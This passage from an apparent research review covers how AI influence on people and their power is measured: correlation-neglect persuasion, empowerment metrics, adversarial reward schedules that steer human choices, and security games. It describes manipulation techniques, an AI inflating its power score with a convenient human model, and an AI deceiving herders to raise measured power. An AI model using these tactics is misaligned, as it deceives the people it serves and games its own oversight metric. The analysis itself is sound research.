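Return to the prosecutor who commits to an honest disclosure rule, and suppose the judge sees m copies of one test result but takes them for m separate tests. The test reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction f of innocent ones. The judge starts with odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and multiplies them by 1/f for each copy. To reach even odds, the prosecutor needs

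(3/7)·(1/f)^m = 1, so f = (3/7)^(1/m)

With one copy, f is 43 per cent and the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, as before. With two copies, f rises to 65 per cent and the conviction rate to 76 per cent. With ten, the judge convicts 94 per cent of defendants, although only 32 per cent of those convicted are guilty.

*Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin) proves that a sender with enough signals can make a person who neglects the correlation between them believe almost anything, whatever the true state, with probability close to 1. In one example, there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The receiver acts on a state once it seems at least two-thirds likely, and the sender always wants the receiver to act on the wrong one. The sender can get a Bayesian receiver to do this at most a third of the time.

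With three signals, the sender can fool a receiver who treats them as independent (correlation neglect) half the time. Each signal on its own is correct with probability two-thirds. In state 1, the sender makes all three signals read "1" half the time and exactly two of them read "0" the other half. In the second case, the receiver sees two signals for state 0 and one for state 1, and concludes that state 0 is two-thirds likely. The sender does the reverse in state 0. With ten weaker signals, the success rate rises to two-thirds.

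A Bayesian who knew how the signals were correlated would identify the true state every time, because one or three readings of "1" occur only in state 1. Half the time, the same messages would mislead a receiver who notices no correlation. Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case, because the sender can commit to any pattern, has many signals available and faces such a receiver.

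A test can easily miss this weakness. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that someone with correlation neglect is an ordinary Bayesian when there is only one signal. An evaluation that showed each participant one AI message would therefore classify such a person as rational and underestimate the influence of a long conversation that repeated the same evidence.

Other errors in updating can reduce influence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes a conservative rule, under which a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian one. If the judge gives 20 per cent of the weight to the old belief, the "guilty" report must raise the Bayesian belief in guilt to 55 per cent to secure a conviction. The prosecutor's power then falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

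A sender also has to learn which errors to exploit. Cheng and colleagues trained small language models to persuade simulated courts. Models trained against varied courts changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only against Bayesian ones. The courts were also language models, so the gain could be larger or smaller with people.

### What people assume about an AI

A level-k model of a user must specify what the user believes about the AI. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied one such belief, that an AI can predict what a person will do. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory, for online experiments. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the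 contents were already fixed but did not know the prediction.

Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. In one experiment, 41 per cent of people still took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger experiment, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with the AI and 15 per cent with a random mechanism. Although no AI was predicting anything in either experiment, mentioning one had an influence of almost 0.3 in the larger experiment.

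A perfect maximiser who reasons about what each choice causes would take both boxes in every condition. Noise alone would not make choices differ between conditions, because the payoffs are the same. Naito and Shirado suggest that some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, a person who reasons this way values Box B alone at 3p and both boxes at 1 + 3(1 − p), and so prefers Box B alone if p is above two-thirds.

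On average, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent, which is slightly too low for this reasoning to favour Box B alone. But adding noise to the reasoning brings its predictions close to the observed choices. In the random condition, 15 per cent took only Box B, which implies a β of about 1.7 per dollar. At p = 0.62, Box B alone seems only 28 cents worse than both boxes, and the same β predicts that 38 per cent will take it. This is a rough calculation from averages. Naito and Shirado instead model choices as a mixture of the two kinds of reasoning.

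The belief persisted despite some contrary evidence. When the supposed AI predicted "both boxes" five times in a row, the share of participants taking only Box B fell but was still 31 per cent in the final round. An AI's reputation can therefore influence people even if its predictions are worthless and it recommends nothing.

People's choices also depended on who made the prediction. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, phone data and freelance work, 11 per cent chose the equivalent of Box B alone when there was no prediction, 27 per cent when an AI had made one and 37 per cent when a human expert had. An analyst who used the human figure for the AI would have estimated the AI's influence at 0.26 instead of 0.16.

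### Why a level measured against people may not carry over

The same problem affects estimates of a person's level. A level describes both how far someone reasons and what they assume about the other side. A shopper may expect a salesperson to exaggerate but treat an AI assistant as a reference work. That shopper is at level 2 with the salesperson and level 1 with the assistant, and in a case like the judge's, this difference raises the influence from 0 to 1. Someone else might distrust every AI system and ignore advice they would accept from a person. Believing that an AI is a good predictor is different from thinking about what its operator wants, so the Newcomb results do not show which of these mistakes is more common.

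Measured levels change with the game, even when both players are human. In *Cheap Talk Games*, the same Taiwanese participants played a five-state game like Cai and Wang's and a simpler one with three states. In the simpler game, the results were closer to equilibrium and more senders counted as level 2. A chat interface may make an AI's incentives easier or harder to see than a payoff table does, which could raise or lower the measured level.

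Knowledge of people's reasoning levels in some games can help predict their choices in others. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, instructed language models to reason at different levels, fitted the mixture of levels to human data from a few games, and used it to predict people's first moves in 1,500 new games. On average, these agents assigned 1.48 times as much probability to people's actual choices as a cognitive hierarchy model did. This is evidence that the mixture transfers between games, but it doesn't show that the mixture transfers from human opponents to AI ones.

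The possible error is large. In Cai and Wang's classification, 3 of 32 receivers believed a sender whose bias they knew. An analyst who applied that share to the judge case would predict an influence of 0.09. If the 11 receivers who ignored messages did so only because they knew the sender's bias, and would believe an AI that seemed neutral, the influence would be 0.44. An experiment to find out which figure is closer would need to keep the messages and payoffs the same and vary both whether the sender is a person or an AI and whether receivers can see what the sender gains.

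## How the human model changes measures of a person's own power

An AI system that talks a tenant out of leaving a building can have the same influence as one that locks the door, because both make the tenant less likely to leave. But only the lock reduces what the tenant can do. To capture this difference, researchers measure a person's own power, meaning how much the person can achieve in a given situation. The effect of an AI policy is the change in that power compared with a baseline policy. Some measures of power ignore how people choose, while others depend on it so heavily that a wrong human model can make a large loss look like a gain.

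### Empowerment

The best-known measure that ignores how people choose is called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. For a person, this is the most information, in bits, that their actions could carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S), with the maximum over all ways of choosing the action A

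Here I(A; S) is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the later state S. If each of k options leads with certainty to a different state, empowerment is log₂ k bits, so eight options give 3 bits.

Empowerment is a maximum, so it describes what a person could do and does not predict what they will do. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a choice of 100 actions, where 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If a person picks uniformly at random, their action carries about 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state, because they almost never pick the unusual action. Their empowerment is 1 bit, because they could pick that action half the time.

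Empowerment also does not depend on what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two policies for an assistant over three time steps. Under the first, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but cannot reach any of their four possible goals. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. Under the second, the switches do nothing and the person can reach whichever goal they like. This allows only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three steps, or no goal at all), or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would choose the first policy, even though it leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

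In simulations of 50,000 random situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and a measure based on goals ranked about four in five pairs of situations the same way. However, the simulated people were perfectly rational, and every outcome was a possible goal. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks if there are finitely many states and the likely tasks do not favour particular directions. Without those conditions, a highly empowered agent may barely be able to adapt.

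### From one goal to power in bits

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes building AI systems that aim to increase human power without learning what any particular person wants. They revised the proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their metric starts from a model of what a person with a given goal would do in each state. In the 2025 version, the modelled person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula.

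A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The AI first calculates the person's capability C(g) for each possible goal. Capability is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, and 0 if the interaction has ended without it. Otherwise it is the expected capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ. C(g) is therefore the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, reduced for delay. The AI then combines the goals:

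I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum over all possible goals

The exponent ζ, which must be above 1, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The logarithm makes power add up across unrelated situations. Heitzig and Potham derive both features from axioms, but choosing the axioms is a value judgement.

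They also prove that I is at least as large as empowerment for a fully rational person who makes a single choice, when each outcome is a separate goal and ζ = 1. A rational person who wants outcome s takes the action that makes s most likely, so I = log₂ Z, where Z is the sum over outcomes of the highest available P(s|a), and P(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to s. Dividing each of those highest probabilities by Z gives a probability distribution q. P(s|a) is never more than Z times q(s), so the KL divergence of P(·|a) from q is at most log₂ Z bits for every action. The mutual information between action and outcome can't exceed the average of this divergence over actions, so empowerment, which is the maximum mutual information, is at most log₂ Z.

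The result fails for people who choose noisily enough. Suppose a remote control has two buttons, and each produces its intended outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other outcome 10 per cent of the time. Empowerment is 0.53 bits whoever holds the remote. With ζ = 1, I is 0.85 bits for a maximiser and 0.61 at β = 2, but at β = 1 it is 0.38, which is below empowerment. If the buttons worked perfectly, the two measures would be equal for a maximiser, and any noise in the person's choices would push I below empowerment.

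### How many options should an AI offer?

Suppose an AI assistant decides how many options, k, to show someone, and each option fulfils a different goal. The option that fulfils the person's goal has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. Leaving out discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person attains their goal with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

All k goals have the same capability, so their power is

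I(k) = log₂(k·C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ·log₂ e^β − ζ·log₂(e^β + k − 1)

Adding an option adds a goal but makes every goal harder to attain. Power is greatest where the two effects balance, which means setting the derivative with respect to k to zero:

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the best menu has about 6 options at β = 2 and 147 at β = 5. An AI that maximised empowerment would add options without limit.

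| Person | Chance of attaining a goal, 6 options | Chance, 147 options | Power in bits, 6 options | Power in bits, 147 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| β = 5 | 97% | 50% | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| β = 2 | 60% | 5% | 1.1 | −1.6 |

An AI that assumes β = 5 offers a person 147 options and calculates that they have 5.2 bits of power. If β is really 2, the person has −1.6 bits of power with 147 options and would have had 1.1 bits with six. The AI would record the switch from six options to 147 as a gain of 2.7 bits, when it is a loss of about the same size.

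The opposite mistake reduces a person's power by about as much. If the AI assumes β = 2 when the person's β is 5, it offers six options, which gives the person 2.5 bits of power instead of a possible 5.2. But the person still gets what they want 97 per cent of the time, and the AI underestimates their power instead of overestimating it.

Overestimating a person's power does further damage when an AI serves several people. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to favour whoever has the least power, and in their 2025 version the weight on a small change in someone's power halves with each bit of power that person already has. The AI in the example overestimates the person's power by almost 7 bits, so it gives that person's gains and losses about a hundredth of the weight they should have.

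An AI can do much better by treating β as uncertain. If 2 and 5 are equally likely, the menu with the highest average power has about 31 options. It gives the person 0.3 bits of power if β is 2 and 4.4 bits if β is 5. Either way, the person has only about 0.8 bits less than the best menu for them would give, whereas acting on the wrong β loses them more than 2.6 bits.

At the menu formula's best k, a person's chance of getting what they want is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, or about half when ζ = 2. Many people wouldn't call a menu empowering if they failed to get what they wanted half the time. A higher ζ produces shorter menus and more reliable choices, but ζ expresses how much reliability ought to count, so no experiment can determine its right value.

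The formula also assumes a flat list in which every wrong option is equally tempting. Suppose the AI sorts 12 options into four groups of three, and the person values each group by their chance of getting what they want from it. At β = 2, grouping raises their power from 0.95 bits to 1.5, which is more than any flat list can give them. An AI that relied on the formula would remove options instead of grouping them.

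### Why power can be negative

Power is negative when the sum inside the logarithm is below 1. With 147 options and β = 2, the sum is 147 × 0.048² = 0.34, and log₂ 0.34 is about −1.6.

A person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has zero bits of power. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, then with ζ = 2 the sum is k × (1/k)² = 1/k and the person's power is −log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham interpret this as all the power belonging to "nature". They prefer ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, from −log₂ k for pure chance to log₂ k for full control.

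A score of −1.6 therefore means that the person has less power than someone with no choice at all. The score is this low because of the strong preference for reliability. The long menu gives the person a 4.8 per cent chance of getting the outcome they want, about seven times the average chance of 0.7 per cent they would have if someone else picked one of the 147 outcomes for them. With ζ = 1, the menu would score 2.8 bits.

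The negative score also depends on which goals the analyst counts. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the person's current one, to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps individual power at or above zero. The menu calculation counts only final outcomes. Adding one goal that the person has already attained raises the sum by 1, and the scores at β = 2 become 0.4 bits with 147 options and 1.6 with six. The short menu still scores higher, but the long menu's score is no longer negative, so its sign no longer serves as a warning.

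### Measuring power from behaviour

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a measure that needs no explicit human model. Their "effective empowerment" is a discounted sum over time of the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state, given how the person behaves now. The AI estimates it from observed behaviour and learns to increase it. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained this way scored 91 points in one kitchen, while one that acted at random scored 69. The assistants played with a simulated human, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of tests on real people as a limitation.

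Doing without a human model has a cost, because information does not distinguish purpose from noise. Consider someone with one fixed goal who faces six options, each leading to a different outcome:

| Person | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| β = 2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Chooses at random | 2.6 | 2.6 | −2.6 |

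The maximiser always takes the same option, so observing its action gives no new information, while the random chooser's action gives the most. If the AI pools behaviour across many people with evenly spread goals, all three rows show an effective empowerment of 2.6, so the measure cannot distinguish them.

A human model also returns when Myers and colleagues connect their measure to what people want. They prove that for a Boltzmann-rational person and a long enough time horizon,

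√E ≤ (β/e)·J

where E is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward. The proof assumes that possible rewards are spread evenly over states and that every state is reachable. Rearranged, it guarantees an average reward of at least e·√E/β. For the same measured E, an analyst who assumes β = 2 when it is really 5 overstates that guarantee two and a half times.

### When to ask for confirmation

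An explicit model of mistakes can also give an AI a reason to check before it acts. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person wants an AI to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The AI acts only after an order and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers disagree, the process starts again. The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted by γ per step, is

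C = γ^k·(1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k·(1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator of C covers a round in which every answer is right, and the denominator accounts for rounds that end in disagreement. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. An AI that maximizes only the person's current power therefore asks once. The 2025 version of the paper recommended asking twice because it did not discount for the time the final, successful round takes.

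With the same γ, the best number of confirmations rises and then falls as the person's error rate increases. It is none at an error rate of 1 per cent, one at 10 per cent, two at 30 per cent and none at 49 per cent, because someone who answers almost at random is too unlikely to confirm a correct order. Heitzig and Potham point out that an empowerment maximiser would have no reason to ask at any error rate, because empowerment does not account for mistakes.

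### What people know about the AI's plans

In Heitzig and Potham's model, people respond to the AI's past actions and commitments rather than to its policy, because they cannot observe the policy. In the mechanised games described earlier, this means that no arrow runs from the AI's decision rules to the person's.

The 2025 paper goes further and assumes the person expects the worst action that the AI has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this rule to encourage commitments, not for realism. In their example, an AI can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the AI secretly plans to do A after button 1 and B after button 2, the person has no reason to prefer either button and gets the task they want half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. If the AI ignores the buttons and always does A, their power is 0. If it labels the buttons and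 commits to the labels, their power is 1 bit for a maximiser and 0.6 bits at β = 2. The AI therefore has a reason to explain what it will do and keep its commitments.

Real users may guess the plan, for example from the layout of the buttons. A rational user who guesses correctly has 1 bit of power, even though their power under the model is −1. Other users may trust labels that no longer apply. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two outcomes that delivers the one the user intends 90 per cent of the time, and a rewired version that delivers the other one instead. Someone who uses the rewired version as before never gets what they want. Empowerment is 0.9 bits in both versions, so measuring it would not reveal the change.

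### Wishful models and manipulated expectations

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, especially of human behaviour. In the menu example, raising the assumed β from 2 to 5 raises the highest power score the AI can reach from 1.1 bits to 5.2 without helping anyone. If β varies between situations, the AI also has a reason to move people into those where it expects them to choose well. This might involve giving them clearer information or more time, or it might just exploit an error in the model.

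Their design limits this risk by making the AI favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes the AI less likely to exploit an error fully, but doesn't correct the error. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise note that their guarantees hold for the modelled person, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

An AI with a correct human model could still manipulate people. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. Suppose several herders share a pasture, and each will overgraze it unless they expect the others to retaliate. None of them would retaliate, but an AI that convinced them otherwise could save the pasture and raise everyone's measured power. An evaluator who tracked only the herders' power would record the deception as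 a benefit. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI itself predicts.

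## Predicted and achieved influence in experiments

Heitzig and Potham's warning about convenient human models applies to any AI that uses a model of a person to plan. Some researchers have measured how differently such plans work on the model and on real people by fitting a model to people's choices, searching for the policy that most influences the model, and then trying that policy on new people.

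*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the clearest comparison of predicted and achieved influence. In its main task, a participant repeatedly clicks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The researchers choose one square as the target beforehand. Before each click, an AI "adversary" decides which squares would pay, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Participants see only what their own choice paid, so two squares with equal rewards can look unequal.

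Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier trials, to the choices of 484 people who had done the task under other reward schedules. They then trained the adversary against this network, and 157 new people played against the adversary. For comparison, the researchers built an adversary for a simulated Q-learner. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of each option's reward, updates it after each reward r by Q ← Q + α(r − Q), and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. The table gives the share of clicks on the target.

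| Adversary built for | Played against a Q-learner | Played against the network fitted to people | Played against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

A policy that treated both squares alike would give 50 per cent, so the predicted influence on people was 0.264 and the achieved influence was 0.20. The model's prediction was about a third too high, a modest error compared with the earlier examples, in which two reasonable human models gave values of 0 and 1 for the same influence.

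### Why the simulation was too optimistic

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also point to extrapolation error. The network was trained on data from people facing ordinary reward schedules, and its predictions may be poor in the unfamiliar situations an adversary can create.

Searching for a good policy probably makes this worse. The researchers trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, checked each at nine stages of training, and kept the one with the highest simulated score. A policy can score well because it works on people or because it exploits an error in the model, and choosing the highest score favours both. The simulated influence of an optimised policy will therefore probably be too high on average, even if the model's errors on ordinary schedules cancel out.

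The Q-learner results help to separate these causes. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted another network to 1,000 simulated Q-learners and trained an adversary against it. The target's share was 73.8 per cent against the network and 73.4 per cent against actual Q-learners. The same kind of network and search therefore produced hardly any error when all the learners followed one simple rule. Most of the gap for people probably comes from something the network missed about them, or from the change of sample.

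### A wrong model makes an AI look weak

The off-diagonal cells of the table show a larger error. The adversary built for Q-learners had an influence of 0.08 on the network fitted to people, less than a third of what the adversary built for that network achieved. The network's adversary had an influence of 0.05 on Q-learners.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had reported the same pattern in simulations of this task. A simulated Q-learner picked the target 64 per cent of the time under a fixed reward schedule designed for it, 55 per cent under a simple schedule based on the idea that first impressions count, and 53 per cent under a schedule designed for CATIE, a rival learning model in which people also respond to trends and sometimes just repeat their last choice. When the schedule could react to each choice, the Q-learner picked the target 70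 per cent of the time if the schedule was designed with the right model and 52 per cent if it was designed with the wrong one.

An AI system may therefore show little influence on people in a test only because its model of them is poor. With a better model, it could influence the same people much more. An experiment with one policy gives a lower bound on the AI's power over the participants, and the bound can be very loose.

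### Errors and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the exercise with two other tasks. In one, a go/no-go task, participants press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared and did not see the person's responses. Over 350 trials, 139 people made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary's influence on the chance of an error was therefore about 0.006 per trial. The researchers call the increase modest but note that the adversary had little control. They excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result describes fairly attentive people.

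The other task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, the participant receives 20 units and gives the AI as many as they like. The amount given triples, and the AI decides how much to return. An adversary built to earn as much as possible earned significantly more than a policy of random repayments. Another, built to equalize the two players' earnings, left a significantly smaller gap than random repayments did. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The same method for predicting influence therefore applies whether the aim is to exploit people or to treat them fairly.

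In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later analysed the bandit task (the one with two squares) and the go/no-go task. They replaced the large network with one that has only four hidden units, which is small enough to show where a person's choices tend to settle. They report that a person's tendencies before the manipulation predict their susceptibility to it (correlation −0.60), and that 36 per cent of people resisted.

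This would be useful for finding the people most at risk, but the correlation should be interpreted cautiously. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, random error in measuring that starting point creates a negative correlation by itself. The reported slope is −0.86, and a slope of −1 would be expected if people's final levels were unrelated to their starting levels. George and colleagues also propose an audit that would fit such a network to each user's logged behaviour and flag unusual drift, without access to the AI's policy.

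### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein turned the bandit task into a public contest. Researchers submitted ways of allocating the rewards, again 25 to each option over 100 trials, to get participants to choose the target as often as possible. "Choice engineers" used a quantitative model of learning, while "choice architects" relied on psychological principles such as the strong effect of first impressions. In the static track, entrants fixed the schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could react to each participant's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

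The two published accounts seem to contradict each other. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule was based on the CATIE model and beat schedules based on Q-learning and on qualitative principles. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry, which used no quantitative model, beat every other one in both tracks. They call it RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") because it relies on people's liking for regular patterns. Participants chose its target 69.8 per cent of the time.

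Both accounts can be right because RaCaS was a dynamic entry. No model-based entry beat it, so the organisers' conclusion can hold only among the static schedules. The margins that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the best static entry reached about 65 per cent. The team adds in a blog post, *Behind RaCaS*, that its own best static schedule, also based on psychological principles, reached roughly 64 per cent and did not differ significantly from the static winner.

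Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was not in the contest, but it combined a quantitative model with the ability to react, in almost the same task. Adding it gives all four combinations:

| Basis of the design | Same schedule for everyone | Reacts to each person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative model of choice | about 65% | 70% |
| Psychological principles | about 64% | 69.8% |

Reacting to the person added about 5 percentage points, while the basis of the design made hardly any difference. The comparison is rough, since the 70 per cent comes from a separate sample and each cell holds only one design. But Dan and Loewenstein's simulated Q-learner shows a similar gain, from 64 to 70 per cent. In estimating an AI system's power, its ability to adapt to each user seems to matter more here than whether it contains an explicit model of users.

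RaCaS's standardised effect size of 1.16 implies that participants in the competition varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If Dezfouli and colleagues' participants varied as much, the average for 157 of them would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Their adversary's 6.4-point shortfall against the simulation would then be much too large to be chance, but the 0.2-point difference between the adversary and RaCaS could easily be chance.

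People who followed RaCaS and trusted their experience would have preferred the target without making any mistake in reasoning. They could not see whether the option they did not choose held a reward, and about three-quarters of the rewards they found were on the target side. That works out at roughly 27 rewards per 100 clicks on the target and 21 per 100 on the other option. Even so, they found about 25 rewards on average, no more than someone clicking at random would. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28, and the rest found 24.6.

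Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regularity itself attracts people and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. Their experiment cannot settle this because, as they acknowledge, participants may have liked being able to predict the rewards, enjoyed a sense of control, or wanted to avoid risk. These explanations would give different forecasts for an AI system that offered regularity without control, or control without regularity.

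### Security games with human attackers

In a security game, the attacker knows how likely the defender is to guard each target and picks one to attack, so the defender's policy influences where the attacker strikes. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) objected in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that existing methods for choosing this policy assumed an attacker who responds optimally. The assumption was already in use outside the laboratory, for instance in ARMOR, which helped schedule security at Los Angeles International Airport.

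A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose one guard protects two gates. If the attacker gets through gate A, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 1. If the attacker gets through gate B, the attacker gains only 1 but the defender loses 10. If the attacker meets the guard, neither gains or loses anything. When the guard stands at A with probability x and at B otherwise, the attacker gains 2(1 − x) on average by attacking A and x by attacking B.

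A maximising attacker prefers A as long as x is below two-thirds. The best policy against this attacker sets x at two-thirds and loses 0.33 per attack, assuming the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. But the two gates are then equally attractive, so a Boltzmann-rational attacker attacks B half the time whatever their β, and the defender loses 3.5 per attack on average. Against an attacker with β = 5, the defender's best policy is to guard A about 40 per cent of the time. This attacker then attacks B 2 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.66. Switching from the first policy to the second has an influence of −0.48 on this attacker's chance of attacking B, and no influence on a maximiser's.

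*Beyond Best Response* (2026) gives the usual justification for the assumption about ties: the defender can break them by moving the guard very slightly. This works only for a maximiser, because with x at 0.65 the noisy attacker still picks B 44 per cent of the time. The defender loses an extra 0.27 per attack if it prepares for a noisy attacker and meets a maximiser, and an extra 2.84 if it prepares for a maximiser and meets a noisy attacker.

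Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested defender policies against people in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, extending their 2011 study. Online participants saw eight gates and three guards, along with the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, and chose one gate to open. The researchers used seven sets of payoffs, and at least 80 people played each version of the game. Policies built on quantal response gave the defender a significantly higher average payoff than the perfect-rationality policy in six of the seven sets. In the seventh, the average payoff was also higher, but the difference was not significant.

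Quantal response also did better than COBRA in five of the seven sets. COBRA, Pita and colleagues' method, assumes that attackers may misjudge probabilities and may pick any target close enough to the best. Its weakness was that it ruled out targets below a sharp cut-off. In one game, it left a gate with a small reward and a large penalty almost unguarded because no sensible attacker would choose it, but about 10 per cent of participants did. Quantal response uses the Boltzmann formula, which never gives an option a probability of zero, so the defender keeps some protection against such choices.

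The exact value of the rationality parameter mattered little. Yang and colleagues tried 0.76, estimated from earlier data, and 0.55, estimated from their own participants, and the two policies performed about equally well. The comparison did not include level-k models, which would have nothing to add here because the attacker sees the defender's policy before choosing and doesn't need to predict it.

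These results do not prove that the Boltzmann formula describes attackers well. Another method, MATCH, uses no human model. It only limits the defender's possible loss in proportion to what the attacker gives up by choosing badly. MATCH had beaten plain quantal response in a comparison across more than 100 sets of payoffs. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) asked whether human models were still useful, and ran new experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games.

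They kept the noisy choice rule but changed what it acts on. Their attacker does not calculate expected value. Each target's appeal is a weighted sum of three numbers on the screen: the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. With weights estimated from only 33 people, the new policy had these results in 22 sets of payoffs:

| Participants and game | Opposing policy | New policy significantly better | No significant difference | Opposing policy significantly better |
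|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights re-estimated | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts, who had served in an Israeli intelligence unit, were somewhat closer to maximising than the online workers, with a fitted rationality parameter of 0.91 against 0.77. But they were still far enough from maximising that the policy built for a perfectly rational attacker did worse in all 22 games, though three of the differences were not significant.

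The advantage over MATCH is less secure. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned its main setting, the score for online workers fell from 13–1 to 5–3. Much of the original gain therefore seems to come from better describing what makes targets attractive to people, and less from modelling noise. The researchers also chose payoffs that made the competing policies clearly different, so the choice of model would probably matter less in a typical game.

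A model can also be accurate overall but wrong in the cases that most affect the outcome. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used Nguyen and colleagues' data to compare two ways of training a model of the attacker. One maximised predictive accuracy, and the other maximised the payoff of the defence built on the model. The second usually gave the defender a higher payoff, by up to 33 per cent with eight targets. The paper calculated these payoffs from recorded attacks and did not test the resulting policies on new participants, so the results carry some of the same risk as Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations.

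All these studies report the defender's payoff, which depends on both where people attacked and how well the defender had guarded that spot. A higher payoff is good evidence that one human model is better for planning than another, but it does not measure how much the policy changed the probability of any particular attack.

### Explanations chosen with a human model

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether the explanations given with AI advice can influence decisions on their own. Participants judged, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant will reoffend. Everyone doing a task got the same kind of AI recommendation, but the explanation varied. It showed how much each feature of the case had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

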